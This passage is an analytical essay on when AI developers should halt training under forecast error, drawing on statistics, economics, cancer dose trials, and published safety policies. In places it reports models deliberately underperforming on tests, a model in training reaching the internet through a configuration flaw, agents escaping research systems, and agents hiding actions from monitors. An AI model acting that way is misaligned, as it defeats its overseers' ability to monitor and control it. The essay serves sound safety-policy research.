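Collecting evidence of 100 to 1 takes few trials if a dangerous model would often fail the test, and very many if it would rarely fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how many prompts a model must answer without a single harmful response before a developer can release it. The decision is about deployment rather than training, but the sample size depends in the same way on how much worse one error is than the other.

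Let O be the odds beforehand that the model is dangerous. A clean result justifies release if it is at most 1/(R·O) times as probable for a dangerous model as for a safe one. With an R of 100 and even odds, that is 1 in 100. Kaur defines a dangerous model as one that responds harmfully to a share p of prompts, and a safe one as one that does so half as often. The number of prompts is then

n = ln(100) / ln[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]

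The developer needs 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1%, and 92,097 for 0.01%. These numbers are large partly because Kaur compares two models that are both somewhat harmful. If the safe model never responded harmfully, about half as many prompts would be enough. Starting with a 10% chance of danger instead of even odds also roughly halves the number. Neither change helps much with very rare harms.

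Existing tests are much smaller. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful responses to them 59% of the time. Similar prompts also provide less information than independent ones. If a benchmark has 25 variations on each theme and responses to them have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur calculates that it provides as much information as a set of independent prompts 29% of its size.

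Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's invented example, experts who adapt their attacks succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign therefore favors safety by 9 to 1, and three independent failed campaigns favor it by 729 to 1. But if the experts also succeed against 85% of safe models, a failed campaign favors safety by only 1.5 to 1, and the developer would need 12 independent failed campaigns to reach 100 to 1. A campaign counts as one trial however many prompts it uses, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones.

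To measure the 90%, testers need a model that they know to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Laboratories may have nothing to build from if no model has yet shown the ability. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Several campaigns could then fail for the same reason, and multiplying their evidence would exaggerate the model's safety.

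These numbers suggest that checkpoint tests can measure abilities much more easily than rare behavior. A model that can break into well-defended systems will probably succeed at a fair share of realistic hacking tasks, so a few dozen good tests may be enough to tell whether it has that ability. Detecting a tendency to escape from the test environment once in 10,000 attempts would require tens of thousands of tests at every checkpoint. Even if the model passes every test, the result applies only to the model at that checkpoint, so the developer still has to add the expected gain and its margin before training continues.

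### Waiting to learn or training to learn

Testing again is one way to learn more before taking a step that may be irreversible. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a similar choice about whether to develop a wilderness. Preserving the wilderness has extra value if people may later learn what it is worth, because they can still develop it then but can't restore it once it is gone. Economists call this the quasi-option value, and it doesn't depend on people disliking risk. According to the OECD, it arises when a decision combines uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

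Suppose a developer puts the chance of crossing at 0.5%, and research during a $200 million pause would show for certain whether the model would cross. With the earlier costs, continuing has an expected cost of about $1 billion, and abandoning the run costs $2 billion. Pausing has an expected cost of $210 million, which is $200 million for the pause plus $10 million for the 0.5% chance of having to abandon the run. The developer should pause because that has the lowest expected cost, even though 0.5% is below the 1% limit. The ordinary rule would allow the run to continue because it compares only continuing and abandoning.

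The pause is worthwhile only if the developer learns something from it. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. In AI training, some information arrives during a pause, as researchers improve their tests or find out how much ability attackers need. But the most direct way to learn what more training does is to train more. If that is the only way to learn, a pause only adds delay, and the developer should take a small step instead. The half interval in the example was such a step, and the developer would learn a good deal from it at a 1 in 90,000 risk.

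Even information that will arrive on its own may be a reason for less caution now. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of learning more usually strengthens the case for keeping options open. But *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) describes the opposite effect for a product whose harm, if it turns out to be toxic, grows with total consumption. People who expect to learn how toxic it is can postpone their sacrifices and make them only if the news is bad. But they will also consume much more if the news is good, which exposes them to more risk later and is a reason to cut back now.

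Gollier and colleagues prove that expected learning leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence measures how much more people save when their future becomes riskier. With the standard utility function from the discussion of Weitzman's theorem, this is true only if risk aversion, η, is below 1. The usual range is 1.5 to 4, so for most plausible values people should consume more now if they expect to learn more later.

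The result doesn't transfer directly to a stop rule, because it comes from a model in which damage grows gradually and people can cut back after bad news. A developer is in a similar position while its AI system is well below the threshold and gaining ability slowly, so it can continue now and rely on later tests. When the system is close to the threshold or could jump in ability, bad news may come too late to act on, which strengthens Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting.

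A developer may also continue training when waiting would be best for everyone. Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. For AI companies, one reason may be that the company that pauses bears the losses from the delay, while its rivals can use much of what it learns.

### Finding a safe dose in cancer trials

Doctors already use a sequential quantile rule in the first human trials of cancer drugs to find the maximum tolerated dose, the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often a fifth to a third, suffer severe side effects. They give early patients low doses and raise the dose as they learn. Raising it too fast harms people, but raising it too slowly gives seriously ill patients too little of the drug to help.

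Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998), in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, introduced escalation with overdose control. Before each dose, a computer combines all the results so far into a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient receives the dose that has a chosen probability α of exceeding that maximum. This dose is a lower quantile of the distribution, as with the catch limits in fisheries, because the threshold is the uncertain quantity.

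As Tighiouart and Rogatko (2010) explain in *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials*, the rule is best if an overdose is (1 − α)/α times as bad as an equally large underdose. This is pinball loss again, with R = (1 − α)/α. Several trials have used an α of 25%, which corresponds to an R of 3. In *A Phase Ib, open-label, dose-finding study of alpelisib in combination with paclitaxel*, for example, doctors could use a dose only if the risk of overdosing was below 25%. An R of 99 would require an α of 1%.

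In simulations, Babb and colleagues compared their method with a version of the continual reassessment method, an earlier design without this overdose limit. Their method gave fewer patients an overdose, caused fewer severe side effects, and, despite its extra caution, estimated the maximum tolerated dose about as accurately.

In real trials, estimates of such a threshold narrow slowly. In a trial of the drug R115777 that began in 1999, with possible doses from 60 to 600 milligrams per square metre of body surface, the median estimate after 33 patients was 328, but the 95% range ran from about 160 to 536. The doctors had started with an α of 30% and raised it to 50%, so the next dose was the median. At an R of 99, they would have had to keep the dose near or below the bottom of the range.

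Tighiouart and Rogatko justify raising α during a trial by the greater uncertainty at the start. But the quantile already allows higher doses as the uncertainty shrinks, even if α stays fixed. Raising α as well means treating overdoses as less serious than before, though nothing about the patients has changed. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, warn that some schemes for raising α may recommend incoherent escalation, such as a higher dose straight after a patient has had a severe reaction. Similarly, a developer that lowered R during its run could end up lengthening the interval after an alarming test.

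A good overall record can also hide a serious error. In a trial of the drug ABR-217620, 6 of 39 patients (15.4%) had severe side effects, below the target of 20%. But the doctors had left the type of cancer out of the model. The rate was 36.4% among the 11 kidney-cancer patients and about 7% among the other 28, many of whom received too little of the drug. A developer that pooled checkpoints from pretraining and reinforcement learning could make the same mistake and set a margin too wide for one phase and too narrow for the other.

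The method also depends on the assumed relationship between dose and harm. Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015), in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*, simulated thousands of trials with 30 patients each, an α of 25% and a target of 33% for severe side effects. When the assumed curve had the right shape, the average rate never exceeded 34%. When the true curve was flatter than the assumed one, the rate exceeded the target in some scenarios. The method still found the right dose more often than accelerated titration, a simpler design that doubles the dose until side effects appear. (Its inventors ran the comparison.)

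They ran it because the US Food and Drug Administration had rejected their method for a new trial in 2012 and required accelerated titration instead. The agency also asked for fixed limits. The doctors could never more than double the dose, or raise it by more than half once a moderate side effect had appeared. They had to stop raising it if a third of the patients at one dose had severe side effects, "even if the model recommends it". Rogatko and colleagues object that such designs give more patients the wrong dose. But fixed limits offer some protection when the model is wrong, and that protection is worth more at an R of 99 than at an R of 3. A developer could use the quantile to choose each interval and also cap the interval's effective compute, whatever the forecast.

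## How developers' and regulators' rules allow for forecast error

Since 2023, developers and regulators have written safety margins into their rules, usually as a multiple of computing power, an early warning score or a general duty to be careful. They don't state what probability of crossing a threshold they would accept, or what costs would justify it. To work out how cautious such a rule is, one has to make assumptions about the errors it is supposed to cover.

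### Buffers measured in effective compute

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company promised to test its models for the next level of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. It also promised to test every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them while it still needed six times as much effective compute to reach those abilities.

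The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests because a model may fall just short of triggering the alarm on one test. Training then continues until effective compute has grown fourfold. When the next test triggers the alarm, a further increase of only 1.5 times would bring the model to the estimated danger level. That margin has to cover any error in the estimate.

Other companies chose different testing intervals. OpenAI (2023) described its Preparedness Framework, introduced that December, as a set of processes to "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against" catastrophic risks. The company planned tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and promised an adequate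 buffer but did not give its size.

The table assumes that the error in estimating the amount of compute at which danger begins is lognormal, with one standard deviation equal to a factor of two in either direction. It applies Anthropic's sixfold buffer to all three intervals and shows the worst case, in which the model only just passed its last test.

| Interval between tests | Buffer left at the next test | Chance that the model has already crossed |
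|---|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | Threefold | 6% |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 1.5-fold | 28% |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | None | 50% |

Most models that pass a test will not be just short of the alarm. If a passing model is equally likely to be anywhere in the last fourfold stretch below the alarm, the average chance under Anthropic's rule is about 9%, which would suit an R of about 10. To bring the worst case down to 1%, Anthropic would have had to know where the danger begins to within a factor of 1.2. A fixed buffer is right at only one level of uncertainty, as Christoffersen and Diebold found for any constant margin.

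Some critics thought the intervals were too long. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. The risk could therefore change over a threefold increase or less, which made OpenAI's shorter interval seem wiser, if the company could stick to it. One ability is weak evidence of how often this happens, but a company that sets a buffer in multiples of compute assumes that abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute.

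In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. It also asked its testers for an informal forecast of whether more training and better elicitation would change the results before the next round. This request was close to the checkpoint rule, but Anthropic did not quantify the expected gain or the margin.

### What the current policies require

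METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared three developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three provide for halting development if the developer's safeguards are insufficient for the risk, so a high forecast alone is not enough to stop a run.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around public risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change makes R in the stop rule depend on how much harm Anthropic's own halt would prevent.

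OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models at its "High" capability level and during development for models at its "Critical" level, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains. Only the Critical level can stop a training run. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but management makes the final decision. OpenAI has been rewriting the document since August 2026 because its models are reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

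OpenAI has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it undertakes to treat a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better prompting and tools may bring out more. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and applies "appropriate safety margins" when deciding whether to accept a risk. It sets no numerical limit on the probability.

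Google DeepMind has replaced its fixed testing intervals with alert thresholds. An alert threshold is a test score set low enough to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next tests, which gives the company a safety margin measured in test points. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company draws up a response plan, which its safety councils or another governance body must review and approve, according to the passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The company need not stop the training run when this happens.

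Magic's promise to halt if its tests weren't ready is more automatic. The company set a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, as the deadline for having tests for dangerous abilities. A developer that can't measure a dangerous ability has an almost unlimited spread around its estimate, so it would also halt under the quantile rule. The weakness is the 50% trigger, which is itself a guess about how well a model can program before it might be dangerous in other ways.

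The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring developers to study forecast errors. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for uncertainties such as capability improvements after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out a model's full capabilities, safeguards that people get around, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer would use that record of accuracy to estimate an upper quantile of forecast error. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so two companies with identical records could set their margins at the 80th and 99.9th percentiles and both claim to comply.

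Signatories must also estimate, for each kind of risk that they divide into capability tiers, when they will have a model above the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions. A forecast of dates implies a limit on the risk of a training run. If a company estimates a 5% chance of having such a model by March, and its current run ends in March, the chance that this run produces one can't be more than 5%. Signatories may continue development only if they find the risks acceptable, and they must act if they can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

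| Rule | What the company watches | Margin | What happens at the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Tests spaced by effective compute | Sixfold buffer | Pause unless the safeguards are ready |
| OpenAI, since 2025 | Tests and expert judgement | Treats a model as over the threshold if it can't rule that out | Safeguards during development at the Critical level |
| Google DeepMind | Early warning tests | Alert threshold below the critical level | Reviewed response plan |
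| Magic | Programming score | Early trigger | Halt unless the tests are ready |
| EU Code | Risk tiers and forecast dates | "Appropriate", based partly on past accuracy | No further development if the risk is unacceptable |

### "Cannot rule out"

The most important safety margin in current practice is to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when the developer cannot rule out that it has. OpenAI gives this as its example of a safety margin in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, saying that it has done so out of caution when it was "unable to rule out" a crossing, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological and chemical weapons before it had determined whether the model needed them.

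Under this upper-bound rule, the company compares the threshold with the highest capability it considers credible, rather than with its best estimate. To decide what is credible, it has to choose a quantile of its forecast. Taken literally, the rule would use the 100th percentile, and the company would have to treat every model as dangerous, because no amount of testing makes a crossing impossible. In practice it must treat some small probability as zero. In the earlier worked example, where the chance of crossing was 0.62%, a company that ignores anything below 1% could truthfully say that it had ruled out a crossing, while one that ignores only what is below 0.1% could truthfully say that it couldn't rule one out.

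The rule does put the burden of proof in the right place. If a test is noisy or the testers are unsure they have elicited the model's full capabilities, the range of credible results widens and the alarm goes off sooner, as it should when overlooking a crossed threshold is worse than a false alarm. If a company instead required proof of danger, a worse test would make it less likely to act.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), its 7 August announcement about Astra, describes how the company responded to such a finding. The conclusion rested on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments of a model that already existed in some form, so the main uncertainty was about measurement rather than what further training would add. OpenAI isolated its tests of Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work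 that didn't yet meet the new requirements, but it didn't abandon the model. This response is reasonable if the controls are much less burdensome than a halt.

On 1 September, 25 days later, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones, during which Astra also used two previously unknown flaws. Under expert supervision, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer.

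The early warning was correct, but one correct warning doesn't show which quantile the company acted on. A long record would, because a company that acted at a 1% chance of danger would usually find afterwards that the model was below the threshold. If almost every "cannot rule out" finding was later confirmed as a crossing, the company must have been waiting until danger was likely. Outsiders could see this much sooner if the company published a probability with each finding.

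### What triggered the halts of 2026

According to the companies, none of the main training halts of 2026 was based on a forecast that a particular run would push a model past a threshold.

| Halt | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment | The attack on Hugging Face and early evidence about Astra |
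| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest reinforcement-learning run | Safeguards and evidence of alignment not ready |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had reached the internet |
| Anthropic, November 2026 to January 2027 | The start of pretraining for its next model | A higher standard of security and alignment, not yet met |

Capability played some part in the first halt. In its August post, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical had made stronger safeguards urgent. In September it described the same two weeks as a pause after the incident to harden its training systems. Astra had nothing to do with the attack. The August account is compatible with a stop rule based on capability tests, but in the September one OpenAI was repairing its defences after they had failed.

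OpenAI held back the largest run for longer while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and to test its safeguards. It restarted the run once the new requirements were in place. The company published no estimate of how capable the run would make the model, though someone there very likely made one.

The September halt followed an incident even more directly. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access by exploiting a configuration error in the system that looks up internet addresses, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's later account. Before resuming training after an 11-day pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet, and the company repaired them. It then reported that it had found no route to the internet that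 agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

A decision to restart training needs a margin for forecast error as much as a decision to stop does, and "trivially" is a modest standard. If R is 99, the chance of a serious escape should be below 1% before training resumes, and finding several previously unknown flaws is some evidence that more remain. Outside reviewers did find others. According to The Straits Times, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

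OpenAI has one explicit stop rule that puts the burden of proof on continuing, though it applies to individual activities during training and testing. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Such pauses do little harm, so OpenAI can tolerate many false alarms.

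No incident prompted Anthropic's delay. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was prepared to postpone the run again if necessary. In the meantime, it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems. Anthropic must have believed that the next model would be more dangerous, but it compared its safeguards with a standard and published no accompanying forecast.

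A developer has a sound reason to halt training when its safeguards aren't ready. If it knows it lacks the required safeguards and the next model is likely to need them, it can skip much of the forecasting. Incidents are a worse trigger for halting, because some of the harm has already happened by then.

Both companies now want something more systematic. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though the company calls that an "aspirational north star". By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needed a safety review before it moved from research to internal use, and another before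 release. A safety case would be a natural place to state a forecast, its past errors and the margin, but OpenAI has not promised to include them.

Amodei wants the law to require an assessment of alignment, monitoring and security risks before training begins, and to let regulators block training if they judge the risks unacceptable. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would discover that, and worries that any company that wanted to could game a required risk report. A numerical limit on the probability of harm wouldn't remove the problem, since the company would still supply the estimate, but outsiders could compare its estimates with what happened.

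### Limits on loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed tying halts to a quantity that developers can forecast well. Companies would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not train past a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast the strength of a model after pretraining, and he published the company's loss curve in reply.

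It is hard to decide where to set the limit. Pachocki gives the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, with striking abilities in mathematics and hacking appearing below 0.8. He stresses that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level. A developer could therefore forecast a model's log perplexity almost perfectly and still not know whether 0.70 is dangerous. Choosing a more predictable measure moves much of the uncertainty from the forecast to the choice of limit.

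Loss is also hard to compare between companies, because they split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose one company's model splits a passage into 1,300 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, while another's splits it into 1,600 with an average loss of 0.65. The total loss is 1,040 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, but only the second has fallen below a limit of 0.70. Measuring the loss per character on the same text would fix this.

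A more serious gap is that a limit on loss misses gains from later training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all the progress in that period came from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have stopped hardly any of that progress.

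Companies could also game the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter "Z". It could be extremely capable, but it would predict ordinary text badly wherever a "Z" occurred, and the resulting high loss would make it look less capable than it is. They still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, since loss is at least a concrete number. They think the simplest version of the proposal, a ban for at least the next few months on training models with lower perplexity, would be good but less good than other ways to slow development.

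### A compute limit far below the frontier

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed the most cautious limit. Its draft international agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOPs and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOPs. Governments would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOPs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the upper limit would cost around a million dollars. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already behind the frontier, took about four times as much computation as that limit allows.

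MIRI's technical governance team proposes limiting training compute, though it would prefer to limit capabilities directly. People learn what a model can do only after training it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. But a developer can calculate a run's compute before the run starts, and inspectors can check the figure by monitoring chips, so there is almost no forecast error. The remaining uncertainty is about where to set the threshold, because the team admits that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence requires.

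It argues that a limit that is too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table", while one that is too high would be very dangerous. The team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard. It doesn't say how much worse one error is than the other or give a probability distribution, but we can work out what kind of beliefs would support its limit. Suppose the best guess is that superintelligence needs 10²⁷ FLOPs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 orders of magnitude. The largest run the stop rule would allow is then as follows.

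| R | Acceptable chance that the run is large enough | Largest run allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
| 99 | 1% | 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| 999 | 0.1% | 10²³ FLOPs |

With this much uncertainty, a limit a thousand times below the best guess needs an R of only 99. The fog does most of the work, just as poor knowledge of a fish stock would close a fishery at that ratio. (These figures are invented, and someone who thought the danger much further off would get a higher limit.)

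The obvious objection to the limit is that it would stop many harmless training runs. MIRI's team concedes that today's frontier models, which are far above the limit, aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with 38 times the permitted computation. That model is evidence about where the cliff is, and a driver in fog has no such evidence. With Meta's methods, the chance that 10²⁴ FLOPs would produce a superintelligence is practically zero, so the bell curve in the example should have no tail there. A driver also loses little by braking, but the loss from prohibiting useful models could be large.

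The team replies that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year, or faster on recent evidence. If the agreement takes one or two years to come into force, a run of 10²⁴ FLOPs will then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs today, which is about the level of DeepSeek-R1. The team adds that tests may miss some of what current models can do, so the most advanced models could be closer to being dangerous than they appear. It also argues that false alarms would do less harm because people could go on using existing models, including those above the limit, and the agreement allows exceptions for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

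These replies justify setting the limit below the frontier, but perhaps not this far below. If algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, it would be more than three years before a training run at the limit could match the largest Llama 3 model. The agreement would also restrict research on new algorithms, and if that worked, algorithms would mostly stop improving. The low limit therefore makes most sense as insurance against secret or unexpected progress in algorithms. Its value depends on how likely such progress is, which the team doesn't estimate, though it does give a trend.

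## Deciding when the costs or probabilities are disputed

To apply the stop rule, a developer needs a cost ratio R and a probability of crossing p. Reasonable people may disagree about both but can often still agree on whether to stop, because many values of R and p lead to the same decision.

### The ratio at which the decision flips

Setting the expected costs of halting and continuing equal, and solving for R instead of p, gives

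R_flip = (1 − p)/p

The developer should halt if R is above this value and continue if it is below. In the running example, where the median forecast is 50 and the threshold is 70, normal errors give a 0.62% chance of crossing and a flip ratio of 160. The heavy-tailed errors with the same middle give a 3.3% chance and a flip ratio of about 29. (If halting costs the same whether or not the model would have crossed, each flip ratio is higher by exactly one.)

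The table applies both ratios to three of the earlier estimates of harm, with a false alarm again costing $2 billion.

| What crossing leads to | R | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime 1% higher for one year | 2.5 | Continue | Continue |
| A 1% chance of a pandemic that kills a million people | 50 | Continue | Halt |
| A 10% chance of the same pandemic | 500 | Halt | Halt |

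Someone who expects only a little more cybercrime and someone who sees a 10% chance of a pandemic have estimates of R that differ by a factor of 200, but neither needs to know the shape of the tail of the forecast errors to decide whether to halt training. The shape matters only to people whose R is between 29 and 160, so they are the ones who should fund more research on forecast errors.

Publishing the flip ratio also shows what values a decision implies. A developer that continues training at a 3.3% chance of crossing the threshold is acting as if a missed crossing were less than 29 times as bad as a false alarm, which here means an expected harm of less than $60 billion. Outsiders can dispute that figure without access to the model.

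If people disagree about p but agree on how much to trust each estimate, they can take a weighted average. Giving the normal and heavy-tailed forecasts equal weight makes p about 2% and the flip ratio about 50. The decision is harder if they also disagree about the weights.

### Deciding without probabilities

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. Under maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax regret, they choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, where regret is the difference between the outcome they got and the best they could have got in the same circumstances.

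Maximin and minimax regret can disagree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake seems to be dying. Scientists think that adding a chemical might save it, but that the lake might also recover without the chemical or die despite it. Losing the lake counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5. The worst outcome is −17 with the chemical and −12 without it, so maximin favors leaving the lake alone. The greatest possible regret is 5 with the chemical and 7 without it, so minimax regret favors adding it. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case. Others prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits.

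For a stop rule, the largest regret from halting is the cost of one false alarm, and the largest regret from continuing is R times that. A developer that minimises its maximum regret therefore halts whenever R is above 1, whatever the forecast. It would halt a run with a median forecast of 10 as well as one with a median forecast of 69. Maximin gives the same answer in this simple case. The two rules differ if halting costs $2 billion whether or not the run would have crossed the threshold, and a missed threshold costs $3 billion. Maximin then favours halting, because its worst case is $2 billion rather than $3 billion, but minimax regret favours continuing, because the largest regret is $1 billion from continuing and $2 billion from halting.

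Neither rule suits routine use, because almost any run could conceivably cross a threshold. The developer could exclude crossings it considers impossible, but it would then have to decide how improbable a crossing must be to count as impossible. Companies face the same difficulty when they say they cannot rule something out.

### The worst case within a range

A developer that can't defend a single probability can usually defend a range. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out a rule for this situation. The decision-maker calculates the expected value of each option under every probability distribution it takes seriously, keeps the lowest value for each option, and chooses the option whose lowest value is highest. In terms of costs, and with p known only to lie between p_low and p_high, the developer should halt when

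R × p_high > 1 − p_low

Suppose the estimates run from 0.1% to 3% and R is 50. Measured in multiples of the cost of a false alarm, the worst-case expected cost is 50 × 0.03 = 1.5 for continuing and 1 − 0.001 = 0.999 for halting, so the developer should halt. If a false alarm costs $2 billion, that is $3 billion for continuing and just under $2 billion for halting.

The rule judges continuing by a high probability of crossing and halting by a low one. Both can't be right, but in practice the low probability hardly matters. Raising it from 0.1% to 1% only reduces the score for halting from 0.999 to 0.99, so the rule amounts to comparing the highest credible probability with 1/R.

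Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about consistent preferences. The most distinctive assumption is uncertainty aversion. Roughly, a person who is indifferent between two uncertain options must like a mixture of them at least as much as either one. The derivation shows that this attitude is coherent, but it doesn't show that everyone should have it.

The rule also gives the most pessimistic forecaster great power. If a new forecaster puts the chance of crossing at 20%, the developer has to halt at any R above 5, even if everyone else's estimate stays below 3%. The group therefore needs a standard for admitting estimates, such as a record of past forecasts, and it should agree on that standard before it knows anyone's estimate for the run.

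### When either action is permissible

A more permissive rule treats an action as acceptable if it has the lowest expected cost under at least one plausible probability. The philosopher Isaac Levi called such actions E-admissible (Stewart 2025, *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*). When R is 50, the break-even probability is just under 2%. The plausible range of 0.1% to 3% includes probabilities above and below that, so the rule allows the developer to either halt or continue.

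*Objective and Subjective Rationality* connects this with the worst-case rule. It calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every probability in the set, and subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. In the example, neither action is objectively rational, but halting is subjectively rational. The next table shows how much the rules differ when p is between 0.1% and 3%.

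| Rule | Continue | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | R below 1 | R above 1 |
| Worst-case expected cost | R below 33 | R above 33 |
| Average of the two ends (1.55%) | R below 64 | R above 64 |
| E-admissibility | Required below 32, allowed up to 999 | Allowed from 32, required above 999 |

Stewart notes that critics find E-admissibility too permissive. Here it permits either halting or continuing for every R from 32 to 999, which covers most of the ratios that a developer worried about a pandemic would use. A company under commercial pressure would presumably continue each time and could truthfully call that permissible. It would also have a reason not to investigate further, because a vague forecast keeps both actions open. The worst-case rule reverses this incentive, since a developer that wants to continue has to lower the top of the forecast range. The Internet Encyclopedia of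 Philosophy describes a similar argument about the burden of proof, in which companies have a reason to gather evidence if they must show their products are safe, but may prefer not to if they can continue until someone else proves harm.

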